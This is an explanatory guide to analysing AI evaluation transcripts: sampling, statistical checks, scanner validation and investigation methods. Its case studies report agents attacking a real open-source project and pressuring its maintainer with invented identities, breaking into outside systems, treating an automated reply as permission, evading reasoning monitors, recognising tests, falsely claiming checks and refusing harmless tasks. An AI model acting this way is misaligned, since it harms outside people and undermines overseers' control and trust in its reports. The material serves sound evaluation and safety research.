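Free probing and the automated sweep both start on the first day because neither depends on the other's results yet. The testers don't see the sweep's scores for three days, so if both methods reveal the same problem, the team has two fairly independent reasons to take it seriously. The drawback is that the testers may spend hours in an area where the sweep would have shown nothing of interest.

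The team is limited to three leads because it has eight person-days to investigate them, a little under three for each. Ten leads would get less than a day each, and the report would probably contain no established findings. The team should choose leads by how serious the harm would be if they were real and how much three days of work could settle, and list the others in the report as unresolved.

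The right balance also depends on the model. A team assessing a small update to a model it knows well could spend less time on free probing and concentrate on what has changed, much as METR did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A model with a new kind of tool would justify more probing, since the old suite may contain no tests for that tool.

With only five days, the team could spend two on the sweep and free probing, one on reading, one on a single lead and one on the report. This would leave no time for the quiet areas, so the report should say that no expert examined them rather than present them as free of problems.

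## How are anomalies found among thousands of transcripts and then measured?

In the ten-day schedule, the small team spends at most four person-days reading transcripts. At 20 minutes each, they can read about 90 of the 2,000 transcripts from Larch's sweep. The team needs rules for choosing those 90 and software to search the rest.

### Choosing which transcripts to read

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) collects the practices of evaluators at UK AISI, CAISI, METR and several other organisations. Many of its rules for choosing transcripts use scores and simple log data, so software can apply them before anyone reads the transcripts. The table adds some likely explanations for each pattern.

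| Pattern in the results | What may explain it |
|---|---|
| A pass in suspiciously few steps | The model found a shortcut or the answer itself |
| A run that stopped near its limit on messages or tokens | A faulty tool, a badly designed task or too small a budget |
| Passes on hard tasks and failures on easier ones | Leaked answers to the hard tasks, or faults in the easy ones |
| Very different scores from repeated attempts at one task | An unreliable tool, or a model that only sometimes refuses |
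| Scores that barely pass or barely fail | A grader that is too strict or too lenient |
| Tool errors in the log | Missing software or permissions |

The rule about hard and easy tasks needs a separate measure of difficulty, such as how long people take to do them. Dubois and colleagues also recommend sampling more from rare categories. In Larch's sweep, the three passes among 100 spreadsheet repairs are among the first transcripts worth reading, because something in them led Larch to proceed without waiting for permission.

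Some of the 90 transcripts should be chosen at random. Larch's false claims to have checked a file could easily occur in runs of normal length with passing scores, and none of the rules in the table would find them. A random sample, unlike transcripts chosen for looking odd, can also be used to put a rough limit on how common a behaviour is. If 30 random transcripts contain no false claims, the 95% upper bound on the share of transcripts with such claims is about 10%.

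Reading the start and end of a transcript is often enough for a first look. When a search has already found a suspicious moment, the five messages on either side of it may be more useful than the whole transcript. Readers should note what they saw and where, since those notes become the hypotheses for the next stage.

### Differences that arise by chance

Software can also compare Larch with its predecessor on anything it can count, such as message length, apologies or tool calls per task. If the team compares 200 such measures and flags every difference that is significant at the 5% level, it will flag about 10 even if the two models don't differ on any of them.

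In a more realistic case, the models differ on 20 of the 200 measures, and the test detects 80% of real differences. The team marks 16 real differences and about nine false ones (5% of the other 180). Over a third of its 25 findings are wrong, and the team can't tell from the list which ones they are.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among all findings. A standard method for limiting it, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, starts by ranking the p-values from smallest to largest. With m measures and a chosen limit q, the team finds the largest rank k for which

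p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/m) × q

and keeps the findings up to that rank. With 200 measures and a limit of 10%, the smallest p-value must be no more than 0.0005 and the tenth smallest no more than 0.005. If the fourteenth is 0.006, just under its limit of 0.007, and no later one meets its own limit, the team keeps 14 findings and can expect one or so to be false. The 10% is a convention, and *GEMCo* (2026), which applies the procedure to counselling data, describes it as the more lenient of the two usual choices. The standard guarantee also doesn't cover every way in which measures can depend on each other, and transcript measures overlap a good deal, because a longer run tends to have more of everything.

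A simpler and stronger check is for the team to write down its 25 suspected differences and test only those on new attempts. About 13 of the 16 real differences will show up again, along with 5% of the nine false ones, which is less than one. The share of wrong findings falls from 36% to about 3%, but the check takes extra computing time and misses about three real differences. New tasks are better than new attempts at the old ones, because a quirk of an old task will reappear in every attempt.

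In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested AI-driven searches for patterns in a model's behaviour, such as the dishes for which it writes longer recipes in French than in English. They judged each pattern by whether it held up in 100 new queries. Without a statistical test, the search methods had false discovery rates between 40% and nearly 100%.

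The researchers then used half of each method's queries to find patterns and the other half to test them. This lowered the false discovery rate to roughly their 10% target, but the same total number of queries yielded 36% fewer true patterns on average. Their own method, DISCO, found more true patterns than comparable methods at the same 10% limit. It bases its final standard of evidence on the number of patterns it actually tested rather than on a maximum fixed in advance.

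The searches covered five harmless subjects, including the colour of cats in generated pictures, so the 40% figure does not estimate how often safety findings are false. It is still a good reason to distrust any pattern found in a single pass through the data.

### Building a scanner in seven steps

Evaluators usually need a scanner to count a behaviour that involves meaning, such as refusing a task. Dubois and colleagues describe seven steps for building and using one, with a refusal scanner as their example.

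1. Define the purpose. Models had done unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, and the team wanted to know whether it could trust the scores.
2. Put the logs in a database. The team removed incomplete runs and checked that each model had the same number of attempts.
3. Read some transcripts. In several low-scoring runs, the agent called key steps "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A keyword search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in so many different words.
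4. Narrow the question. "Can we trust the scores?" became "Do refusals account for the failures?", with a list of signals to look for, including changing the subject as well as saying no.
5. Build the scanner. A language model sorted each transcript into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal (the agent still makes real progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without saying so) and critical refusal (it never tries). The scanner read whole transcripts because an agent may refuse at first and comply later.
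6. Validate it by comparing its answers with human labels.
7. Use the results. Evaluators might rerun the refused tasks with different prompts, or test whether refusals predict failure.

In small trials during step 5, the scanner sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading it, so the team rewrote the prompt to clarify the scanner's job. The paper also recommends asking a scanner to explain its answer before giving a verdict and to cite the relevant part of the transcript, since scanners sometimes report content that isn't there.

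In validation on 400 transcripts, the scanner picked the right category 99.0% of the time. On the simpler question of whether the agent had refused, its F1 score was 0.998. F1 combines the share of real cases a scanner finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

Those figures are probably somewhat generous. A single researcher supplied the labels, on the grounds that refusal is fairly objective. While reviewing the results, the team noticed agents that gave up and blamed a broken environment, so it widened the definition of indirect refusal and compared the new version with the same labels. By then the labels had helped shape the scanner, so they no longer provided an independent test. The paper also names both GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 as the scanner model without explaining why, although it advises repeating the validation whenever the model changes.

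Refusals still affect published scores. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can repair faults in running business software. Some models' cybersecurity safeguards occasionally block this harmless work, and a task that is still blocked after three retries counts as a failure. This scoring suits a customer who wants to know whether the job will get done, but a reader interested in ability needs a separate count of refusals.

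### Nine models and 6,390 transcripts

A 2025 case study by the UK AI Security Institute shows how much researchers can learn from simple counting. The institute ran nine models from two unnamed developers on 71 cybersecurity tasks, with ten attempts at each. This produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them longer than 10,000 words. In each task, the agent had to find and submit a hidden piece of text called a flag. It had five tools, a budget of 2.5 million tokens and unlimited submissions. The newest models from the two developers solved 55% of the tasks at least once, two to four times as many as models from early 2024.

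The researchers began by reading some failed attempts from ten tasks. Two models, labeled B4 and B5, refused outright. Three others (A1, B2 and B3) tried for a while and then gave up, for example by declaring the task impossible or asking the user for help. The sample was too small to determine how common these behaviors were.

Message counts showed that B4 was behaving abnormally. Most transcripts contained between 100 and 800 messages, but about 30% of B4's had around 800. In those, 95% of the model's messages were variants of an apology for being unable to comply, mostly typed into the tool for submitting flags. B4 used that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt.

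B4 had therefore refused from start to finish in at least 30% of its attempts. Its failures in those attempts were not evidence that it lacked the ability, and the researchers concluded that B4 might have achieved a much higher pass rate without the refusals. For example, a model that passes 35% of all its attempts and refuses another 30% has passed half of the attempts it engaged with. Even that 50% is uncertain, because the model may refuse some kinds of task more than others.

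Measurements also supported readers' suspicion that some agents wrote longer messages as they gave up. One such message, from A1, began "My dearest friend, after much deep reflection and careful consideration". The median message length was nearly 1,000 characters for A1, B2 and B3, compared with 100 or fewer for the other models. On ten tasks that no model solved, these three models' long messages became more common as the run went on and tended to coincide with gaps in tool use.

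The researchers had set every reasoning model's effort to "high", but another count showed that the models from developer A hardly used their reasoning mode, which may indicate a problem with the setup.

The researchers then searched for keywords and used GPT-4.1 as a scanner. The two methods gave very different results for B5 because they counted different things. The keyword search found a usage-policy warning in 31% of its transcripts, while the scanner found a negligible number of refusals or resignations. The keyword search counted any transcript that contained a phrase at least once. The scanner measured the share of messages that matched a fixed list of statements, and only on a small set of tasks. One refusal in a transcript with 500 of the model's messages would count as 100% in the keyword search and 0.2% in the scanner's results.

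Scanning each message separately was more reliable than scanning whole transcripts, but it cost about £30 per statement to scan ten failed transcripts from each of the nine models. At that price, searching all 6,390 transcripts for one statement would cost around £2,100, though probably less because successful attempts were shorter.

The researchers list several limitations:

- They had no fixed procedure for the manual reading, so they didn't record systematically how often each feature appeared or choose transcripts in a way that would put a limit on its frequency.
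- They estimated the extent of most problems only roughly, since the scanner read a subset of the transcripts.
- They didn't test which problems would disappear with different prompts or a different scaffold.
- The scanner saw one message at a time and didn't read the models' reasoning, and they validated it only with spot checks.

Another weakness is that the first reading covered only failures, so it couldn't reveal passes that a model got by cheating. The message counts gave some protection against this, because no transcript was so short that the model must have guessed the flag immediately. But a model that found a leaked answer after 20 messages would have looked like any other quick success.

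### How many of a scanner's flags are real

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a team has 6,000 transcripts, and in 30 of them the model claims to have made a check it didn't make. If the scanner flags 90% of those 30 and 2% of the other 5,970, it will flag 27 true cases and about 119 false ones, so only about 18% of its flags will be correct.

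This scanner is still useful because it reduces the number of transcripts people have to read from 6,000 to 146. At 20 minutes each, that takes about 49 hours instead of 2,000.

Its usefulness depends heavily on how common the behaviour is. If a share r of transcripts contain it, and the scanner flags a share s of the true cases and a share f of the others, the share of flags that are real is

sr / (sr + f(1 − r))

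| True cases among 6,000 | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 540 | 108 | 83% |
| 30 | 27 | 119 | 18% |
| 3 | 3 | 120 | 2% |

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this scanner. With 30 true cases, it classifies about 98% of the transcripts correctly, but a scanner that never flagged anything would classify about 99.5% correctly. The scanner's F1 score, only about 0.31, shows its weakness better because F1 ignores the thousands of transcripts that it correctly leaves unflagged.

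The raw flag count is also too high, as it was when GPT-5 reviewed τ-Bench Airline. The scanner flags 2.4% of transcripts when only 0.5% contain the behaviour, so a team should never report an unchecked count as a finding.

A second, slower scanner can reduce the number of transcripts people have to read. If it checks only the 146 flagged transcripts, keeps 95% of the true cases and wrongly keeps 10% of the others, people have to read about 26 true cases and 12 false ones. This estimate is optimistic, because two language models may well misclassify the same transcripts.

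The three true cases that the first scanner missed are much harder to find, because they are among 5,854 unflagged transcripts and a random sample of 100 has only about a 5% chance of including one. The team can instead test the scanner on known cases, for example by writing false claims into copies of ordinary transcripts. Planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones, so the detection rate on them may overstate how many real cases the scanner catches.

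### Measuring a scanner's accuracy

The 90% and 2% above were assumed, but in practice the team has to estimate these figures by comparing the scanner's answers with people's labels. It uses one set of labelled transcripts to improve the scanner and keeps another untouched for the final comparison. The people labelling transcripts shouldn't see the scanner's answers, and Dubois and colleagues add that they shouldn't know what result the researchers expect. One careful person may be enough to label a simple fact, such as whether a tool call worked, but judgements about tone or harm need several people.

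Small labelled sets leave a lot of uncertainty. If a scanner catches 27 of 30 known cases, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from about 73% to 98%. If it wrongly flags four of 200 innocent transcripts, its false-positive rate could be from about 0.5% to 5%. Among 5,970 innocent transcripts, that range means between 30 and 300 false flags. Dubois and colleagues list the right size for a labelled set as an open question. For rare behaviours, though, most of the reading time depends on how many innocent transcripts the team has labelled.

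The share of flags that are real also depends on how common true cases are. A labelled set needs plenty of them, so teams deliberately include more than would occur naturally. If half of the set are true cases, 98% of the flags from the scanner above will be real, compared with about 18% in the 6,000 transcripts. The share therefore doesn't carry over from the labelled set to the full one, though the detection and false-positive rates may.

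The best recent measurements concern cheating. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined 11 public datasets of honest and cheating answers and tested six inexpensive language models as detectors on about 5,000 examples from six of those datasets.

| Detector | Accuracy | Innocent examples wrongly flagged | False flags among 5,970 innocent transcripts at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
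| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93.4% | 2.2% | 131 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 93.1% | 3.5% | 209 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 75.3% | 35.3% | 2,107 |

The last column applies the study's rates to the example above and shows that a poorly chosen model can make a scanner nearly useless.

Four of the better detectors performed below their averages on the two datasets of agents using tools over many steps, which resemble the transcripts from a typical sweep in a first assessment. Their accuracy was 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower than on the other datasets, and the share of cheating they caught fell by about 25 to 28 points. Length alone may not explain the drop, because the two datasets also differ from the others in subject, labelling and kinds of cheating. But the study excluded transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens, and many agent runs are far longer.

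Small changes to the input had different effects on different detectors. Removing the tested model's reasoning from the transcript raised one small detector's AUROC from 0.779 to 0.849, but lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's from 0.977 to 0.950. A team therefore can't rely on accuracy figures measured elsewhere and has to validate its own scanner, with its own input format, on transcripts like the ones it wants to search.

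### Tools for readers

Docent, Inspect Scout and Transect help people read transcripts, each from a different starting point. Transluce makes Docent, and UK AISI worked with the company Meridian Labs on both Inspect Scout and Transect, which appeared in October 2026.

| Tool | What the reader starts with | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Docent | A question about a collection of runs | A written report that cites the runs behind each claim |
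| Inspect Scout | A defined pattern to search for | A result for each transcript, with accuracy against human labels |
| Transect | One long run, and a list of activities to identify | A timeline of the run, with links back to the transcript |

Docent suits an evaluator who doesn't yet know what to look for. In an example from Transluce's *Docent Agent*, the user might ask why a new version of a model scores worse than the old one, and Docent would compare the scores and then read the failed runs. It can also apply a question to every transcript and group the answers. In an example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, it finds agents that tried to open nonexistent files and sorts the cases by cause. Docent counts with ordinary database queries, so the counts are repeatable, but it reads transcripts with a language model, whose interpretations may not be. When a pattern looks promising, the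 user can turn it into a more precise rubric and measure how common it is.

Inspect Scout is more useful once the evaluator has defined the anomaly. It can run pattern searches and language-model scanners over thousands of transcripts in parallel. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, it accepts transcripts from several other logging systems, so evaluators don't have to use Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes ready-made scanners for refusals, evaluation awareness and attempts to use unavailable tools.

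For Larch, the team could use Docent to ask what the failed spreadsheet repairs have in common, then use Inspect Scout to count how often Larch stops to ask for permission across all 2,000 transcripts.

Neither step gives much sense of how a run unfolded over several days. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) demonstrate their tool of the same name on one of the trials in which an agent tried to write a research paper. The agent and its 79 helper agents produced about 13 million tokens. The tool put the main agent's activities, the helpers' work, messages from the human operator and token use on one timeline. The timeline showed that the run began with a long period of work on permissions and other practical problems, and that most of the later effort went into writing and reviewing the manuscript. Only two of the main agent's 580 outputs were labelled "Hypothesising".

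A language model assigned those labels five times, and all five agreed for 82% of the outputs. The labels are therefore fairly repeatable, but the judge could have made the same mistake each time. The judge was Claude Opus 4.7, the same model that had done the research, and there were no human labels for comparison. Each output could also have only one label, so the agent may have formed hypotheses in outputs labelled as something else. Pilditch and colleagues accept that a missing label is weak evidence that the behaviour was absent.

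They also warn that these tools leave the analyst free to choose the judge model, the categories, the size of each unit and the statistics. Trying many combinations until a pattern appears causes the same problem as comparing 200 measures, except that the analyst may not have counted the attempts. Transect stores the settings and the judge's answers so that others can check them. It can't make up for having only one run, and Pilditch and colleagues say firmer conclusions would need repeated runs, several tasks and labels from independent experts.

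## How is a concerning behaviour investigated once it has been found?

Scanners and timelines can show that a model did something worrying and roughly how often, but not why, and the right response depends on the cause. For example, Larch might report checks it never made. If one badly worded instruction prompts these false reports, the team can fix the instruction, but if Larch makes them whenever a user expects a check, the developer has to fix the model.

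A targeted analysis looks for the cause in roughly this order:

1. Stop any harm that is still going on, and save the full record.
2. Make the behaviour happen again.
3. Look for faults in the test itself.
4. Change one feature of the situation at a time, such as the instructions, the permissions, the tools or how real everything looks.
5. Restart the run many times from just before the decision.
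6. Put earlier models in the same situation.
7. Turn the finding into a fixed test for later models.

Investigations are less orderly in practice. In one of the best documented, which began in July 2026, UK AISI took about three months to get from a security alert to a study of causes.

### An alert on 28 July

UK AISI compared two cyber ranges, simulated company networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity.

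According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. The agent, which ran on Claude Mythos 5, had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no harm from the incident.

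Within an hour of the alert, the institute ended every run and isolated the machines involved. It later worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the people the agent had contacted.

Stopping is urgent only if the harm can continue. Larch's false claims affect nobody outside the test, so its team can let the sweep finish. Even in an emergency, investigators should preserve the agent's files, the model's version and settings, and every reply from the agent's tools. The replies matter most when the agent was on the live internet, because nobody can restore outside websites to the state the agent found them in.

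The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent spent 34 hours trying to get its code accepted. UK AISI had no system designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran, and acknowledges that one could have caught the behaviour sooner.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The institute then reviewed all 122 runs with scanners and expert readers, and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of these actions belonged to one agent's long campaign, so for statistics it is better to count the runs in which they occurred. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such runs out of 43 for Mythos 5, and the intervals below are calculated from the counts.

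| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 7% |

The five other models had only about nine runs each. Nine runs without the behaviour still leave an upper bound of 28% on how often a model shows it, so the result is weak evidence about any one of these models.

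If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to this behaviour, a gap at least this large would arise about 2% of the time, assuming similar conditions and independent runs. The Hacker News points out that the institute hasn't established that the two models faced matching conditions. The runs also weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. One bad run may have helped cause another, and the uncertainty is larger than the table shows.

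### Faults in the setup

UK AISI's own setup contributed to the incident. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt made the challenge appear to the agent to be unsolvable within the intended limits. The institute also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as intended, needed that instruction.

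The faulty prompt is a plausible cause, since an accidentally impossible task had already led another model to try to get into the institute's systems. But AISI found that the agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

To find out how much the fault mattered, investigators need to know how many runs had it and how many didn't. Suppose 30 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs had the faulty prompt, including six of the nine bad runs. The rate of bad runs would be 20% with the fault and 23% (3 of 13) without it, so the fault would have made no visible difference. If only ten runs had the faulty prompt, including the same six bad runs, the rates would be 60% and 9% (3 of 33), and the fault would be the most likely cause.

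### Searching old records

Once a team knows what to look for, it should search its earlier tests for cases it missed. UK AISI had scanned around 40,000 old transcripts by the time of its technical report, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Anthropic had to search a large set of transcripts after it found that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a first scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents. The scan relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic discovered the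 gap only while assembling material to share with METR.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (about 2%), which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Starting with internet access was sensible. Harmful behaviour takes many forms, but an agent needs a connection to reach an outside system, and a connection leaves traces that are fairly easy to search for. Finding the four known incidents again was a useful but weak check, because a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Claude was also reviewing the conduct of other Claude models, which is a reason to have outsiders check a sample.

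Outside investigators can also request records that an organisation hadn't thought to search. In July, agents from an internal OpenAI evaluation breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI published its findings the same day that METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI risk, published an independent investigation of the agents' alignment. UK AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR for a similar review.

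### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose Larch makes its false claim in 32 of 80 attempts when it can't open the bank statement and the user plainly expects a check. To find the cause, the team changes one feature and keeps everything else the same. UK AISI was already working on such questions before the incident. Its April 2026 post, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, covers methods for understanding when and why models act against users' intentions.

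Larch's team might get these results from 80 attempts under each condition:

| | Larch can open the file | Larch can't open the file |
|---|---|---|
| The user expects a check | 1 false claim | 32 false claims |
| The request doesn't hint at a check | 0 | 1 |

Either making the file readable or removing the hint almost eliminates the false claims seen in the top right. A team that tried only one of these changes would name one feature as the cause, when Larch's false claims depend on both. Teams should therefore usually follow one-factor tests with tests of combinations.

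Four features that can each be present or absent give 16 combinations, but 16 features give 65,536, so a team studying many features has to test a random sample of the combinations.

Rare behaviours also take more attempts to study this way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a behaviour's rate from 40% to 20%, the team needs about 80 attempts under each condition. To detect a fall from 4% to 2%, it needs about 1,140, so it usually helps to find a situation in which the behaviour is common before trying to explain it.

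Realism is probably the hardest feature to isolate, because replacing an obviously invented company with a convincing one may also change the names, the files and the apparent stakes. The agent may still recognise that the company is invented. AISI found in April that an agent called OpenClaw, running in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), could identify the institute by name and infer the identity of a human operator despite initial countermeasures.

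### A simulated version of the attack

On 28 September, UK AISI published results from a simulated test of whether agents attack software outside the scope of a security exercise. The agents had no internet access. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model received a summary of earlier failed attempts, so it didn't have to spend hours getting stuck first.

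GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Commenting on the results, the institute called information from prior incidents a valuable tool for assessing models, so the July incident very probably shaped this test.

The institute's October report describes a simulation it built to measure how common the behaviour seen in the incident is. The simulation has 100 scenarios and was run on eight models. The September results may well come from the same simulation or an earlier version of it.

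Help Net Security doesn't give the number of runs behind the percentages, so their precision is uncertain. If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest number that gives both percentages is 48 each, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% intervals would then be about 17% to 44% for Astra and 1% to 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and chance would still be unlikely to explain the gap. With 480 runs each, the intervals would narrow to about 25% to 33% and 4% to 9%.

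The institute also changed the instructions to tell Astra that only the listed local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, so unclear limits can't explain all the attacks.

Help Net Security reports that Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and that an automatic reply left the decision to the model. Astra sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written it. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission. Astra might attack less often if the reply were a clear no, and rerunning the test with only that reply changed would show how much less.

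The comparison also covers only one kind of misconduct. OpenAI reports that, across its own alignment evaluations, Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be right, because a model can behave better on average but worse in a situation that evaluators learned to test because of an incident.

### Restarting from the moment of decision

On 23 October, UK AISI and Anthropic published separate studies of why Mythos 5 had attacked. UK AISI's study is *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

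Long runs can produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the scaffold periodically replaces the history with a summary, which is called compaction. To use compaction as an experimental tool, the researchers took the transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its code, summarised it, and edited the summary. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached a real person.

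The researchers wrote 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the evaluation and that the model was on the real internet, then tested random selections of them. After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But its attack rate didn't fall, and it attacked in every sample that contained all 16 edits.

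The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 31%). This is worrying, but the explicit ban stopped most of the attacks, which information about the victim had not done. The summary containing the ban otherwise described an attack in progress, and in some samples the model reasoned about this contradiction. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that in ordinary use such a ban would often come from the user or the system's main instructions.

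Anthropic also replayed the run from a particular point. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Restarting makes a rare event common enough to study, but the result is the chance of an attack once the model has reached that point. The overall rate is

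chance of reaching the point × chance of attacking from there

If one run in 43 gets that far, an 83% attack rate from there means attacks in about 2% of all runs.

The comparison with other models is also limited because each had to continue a history that Mythos 5 had written, from a point where Mythos 5 was known to attack. The other models might never have reached that point themselves, and they might have gone wrong at points where Mythos 5 wouldn't. The replays are strong evidence that the models respond differently to this situation, but weaker evidence about which one is safest overall.

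Repeating a test on a newer model can also show whether a fix worked. Ticong reports that in an Anthropic assessment, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of simulation runs, and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%.

### What a model's reasoning can prove

Investigators can read what a model wrote before it acted, or question it separately. Its answers are weaker evidence of why it acted, because it gives them in a different situation. In UK AISI's study, six of the seven models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The wording of the question also mattered. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

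Reasoning written during the task is closer to the decision, but it can be incomplete. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other runs, the model may not have considered the harm, or may have considered it without writing it down.

A model's reasoning can also support conflicting interpretations. In a passage iTnews quotes from the original run, the agent wrote, "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real." Yet it appears to have concluded that the developers it was targeting were part of the exercise.

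This suggests that Mythos 5 may have attacked because it believed its targets were simulated. If so, evidence that changed this belief should have reduced the attacks. The evidence in the edited summaries changed what the model said when questioned, but its attack rate stayed the same.

The result is evidence against the simple explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a model's answer to a direct question may not reflect the assumption it relies on during a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They didn't test this, which would require detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

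The investigators favour the hypothesis of motivated reasoning, in which a model wrongly concludes that its current approach is acceptable instead of weighing the evidence properly. To support this, they listed 15 types of justification that they judged clearly invalid and counted how often models used them. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested. For example, it often inferred that a project's maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file called CLAUDE.md, which gives instructions to an AI coding assistant. People who use such assistants have these files too, so the file is about equally likely to be there whether the maintainer is a person or an AI agent, and it doesn't support one explanation over the other.

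All the invalid justifications favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. This fits motivated reasoning, since that conclusion let the model continue. But a model that has seen many simulated exercises in training might also assume that everything in an exercise is simulated, whether or not that helps it. The researchers also knew that the maintainer was real, and people notice bad arguments more easily when they lead to a wrong answer.

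One way to separate these explanations would be to reverse the incentive by giving the model a task it can finish only if the maintainer is real. If Mythos 5 then gave poor reasons for believing he was real, motivated reasoning would look much more likely. If it still called him simulated, a general bias would be the better explanation.

According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, UK AISI accepts that written reasoning alone can't establish exactly what drove a model's actions. The institute analysed only cybersecurity evaluations, so the same pattern might not appear in other work.

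Bad justifications can mislead a monitor that relies on them, even if their origin is unclear. Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable. OpenAI has found that Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their reasoning, although this evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the models to try. A sensible precaution is to have one reader judge the actions without seeing the reasoning, then compare that judgement with one based on the full transcript.

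### When the behaviour doesn't come back

If a behaviour is rare, repeating a test and seeing nothing wrong is weak reassurance. Suppose that in one run out of 43, on average, Mythos 5 attempts an attack as serious as the one in July. If the institute repeated all 43 runs, it would have a 36% chance of seeing no such attack. It would need 128 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and these could be long, since the attempt in July took more than a day.

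The repeat may also differ from the original in a way that matters, because the developer has updated the model, a website has changed, or the new runs are too short. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic ran a 24-hour alignment review before it used Mythos Preview more widely inside the company. The most concerning behaviours appeared only in later monitored use, and the long, networked runs that worried Anthropic were hard to test in a short time.

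A model may also behave well because it recognises the reconstruction as a test. Of the seven models in UK AISI's restarted runs, only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The researchers think this may be partly because its reasoning showed more awareness that they might be evaluating its alignment. They excluded Astra from that part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

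Bad behaviour in a simulation should therefore count for more than good behaviour. An attack still matters if the model wrote that its target was simulated, because Mythos 5 wrote the same about real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating undesired behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model has said that it is in a simulation. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test is much less informative about how it would behave when it doesn't suspect one. After publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar caution that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

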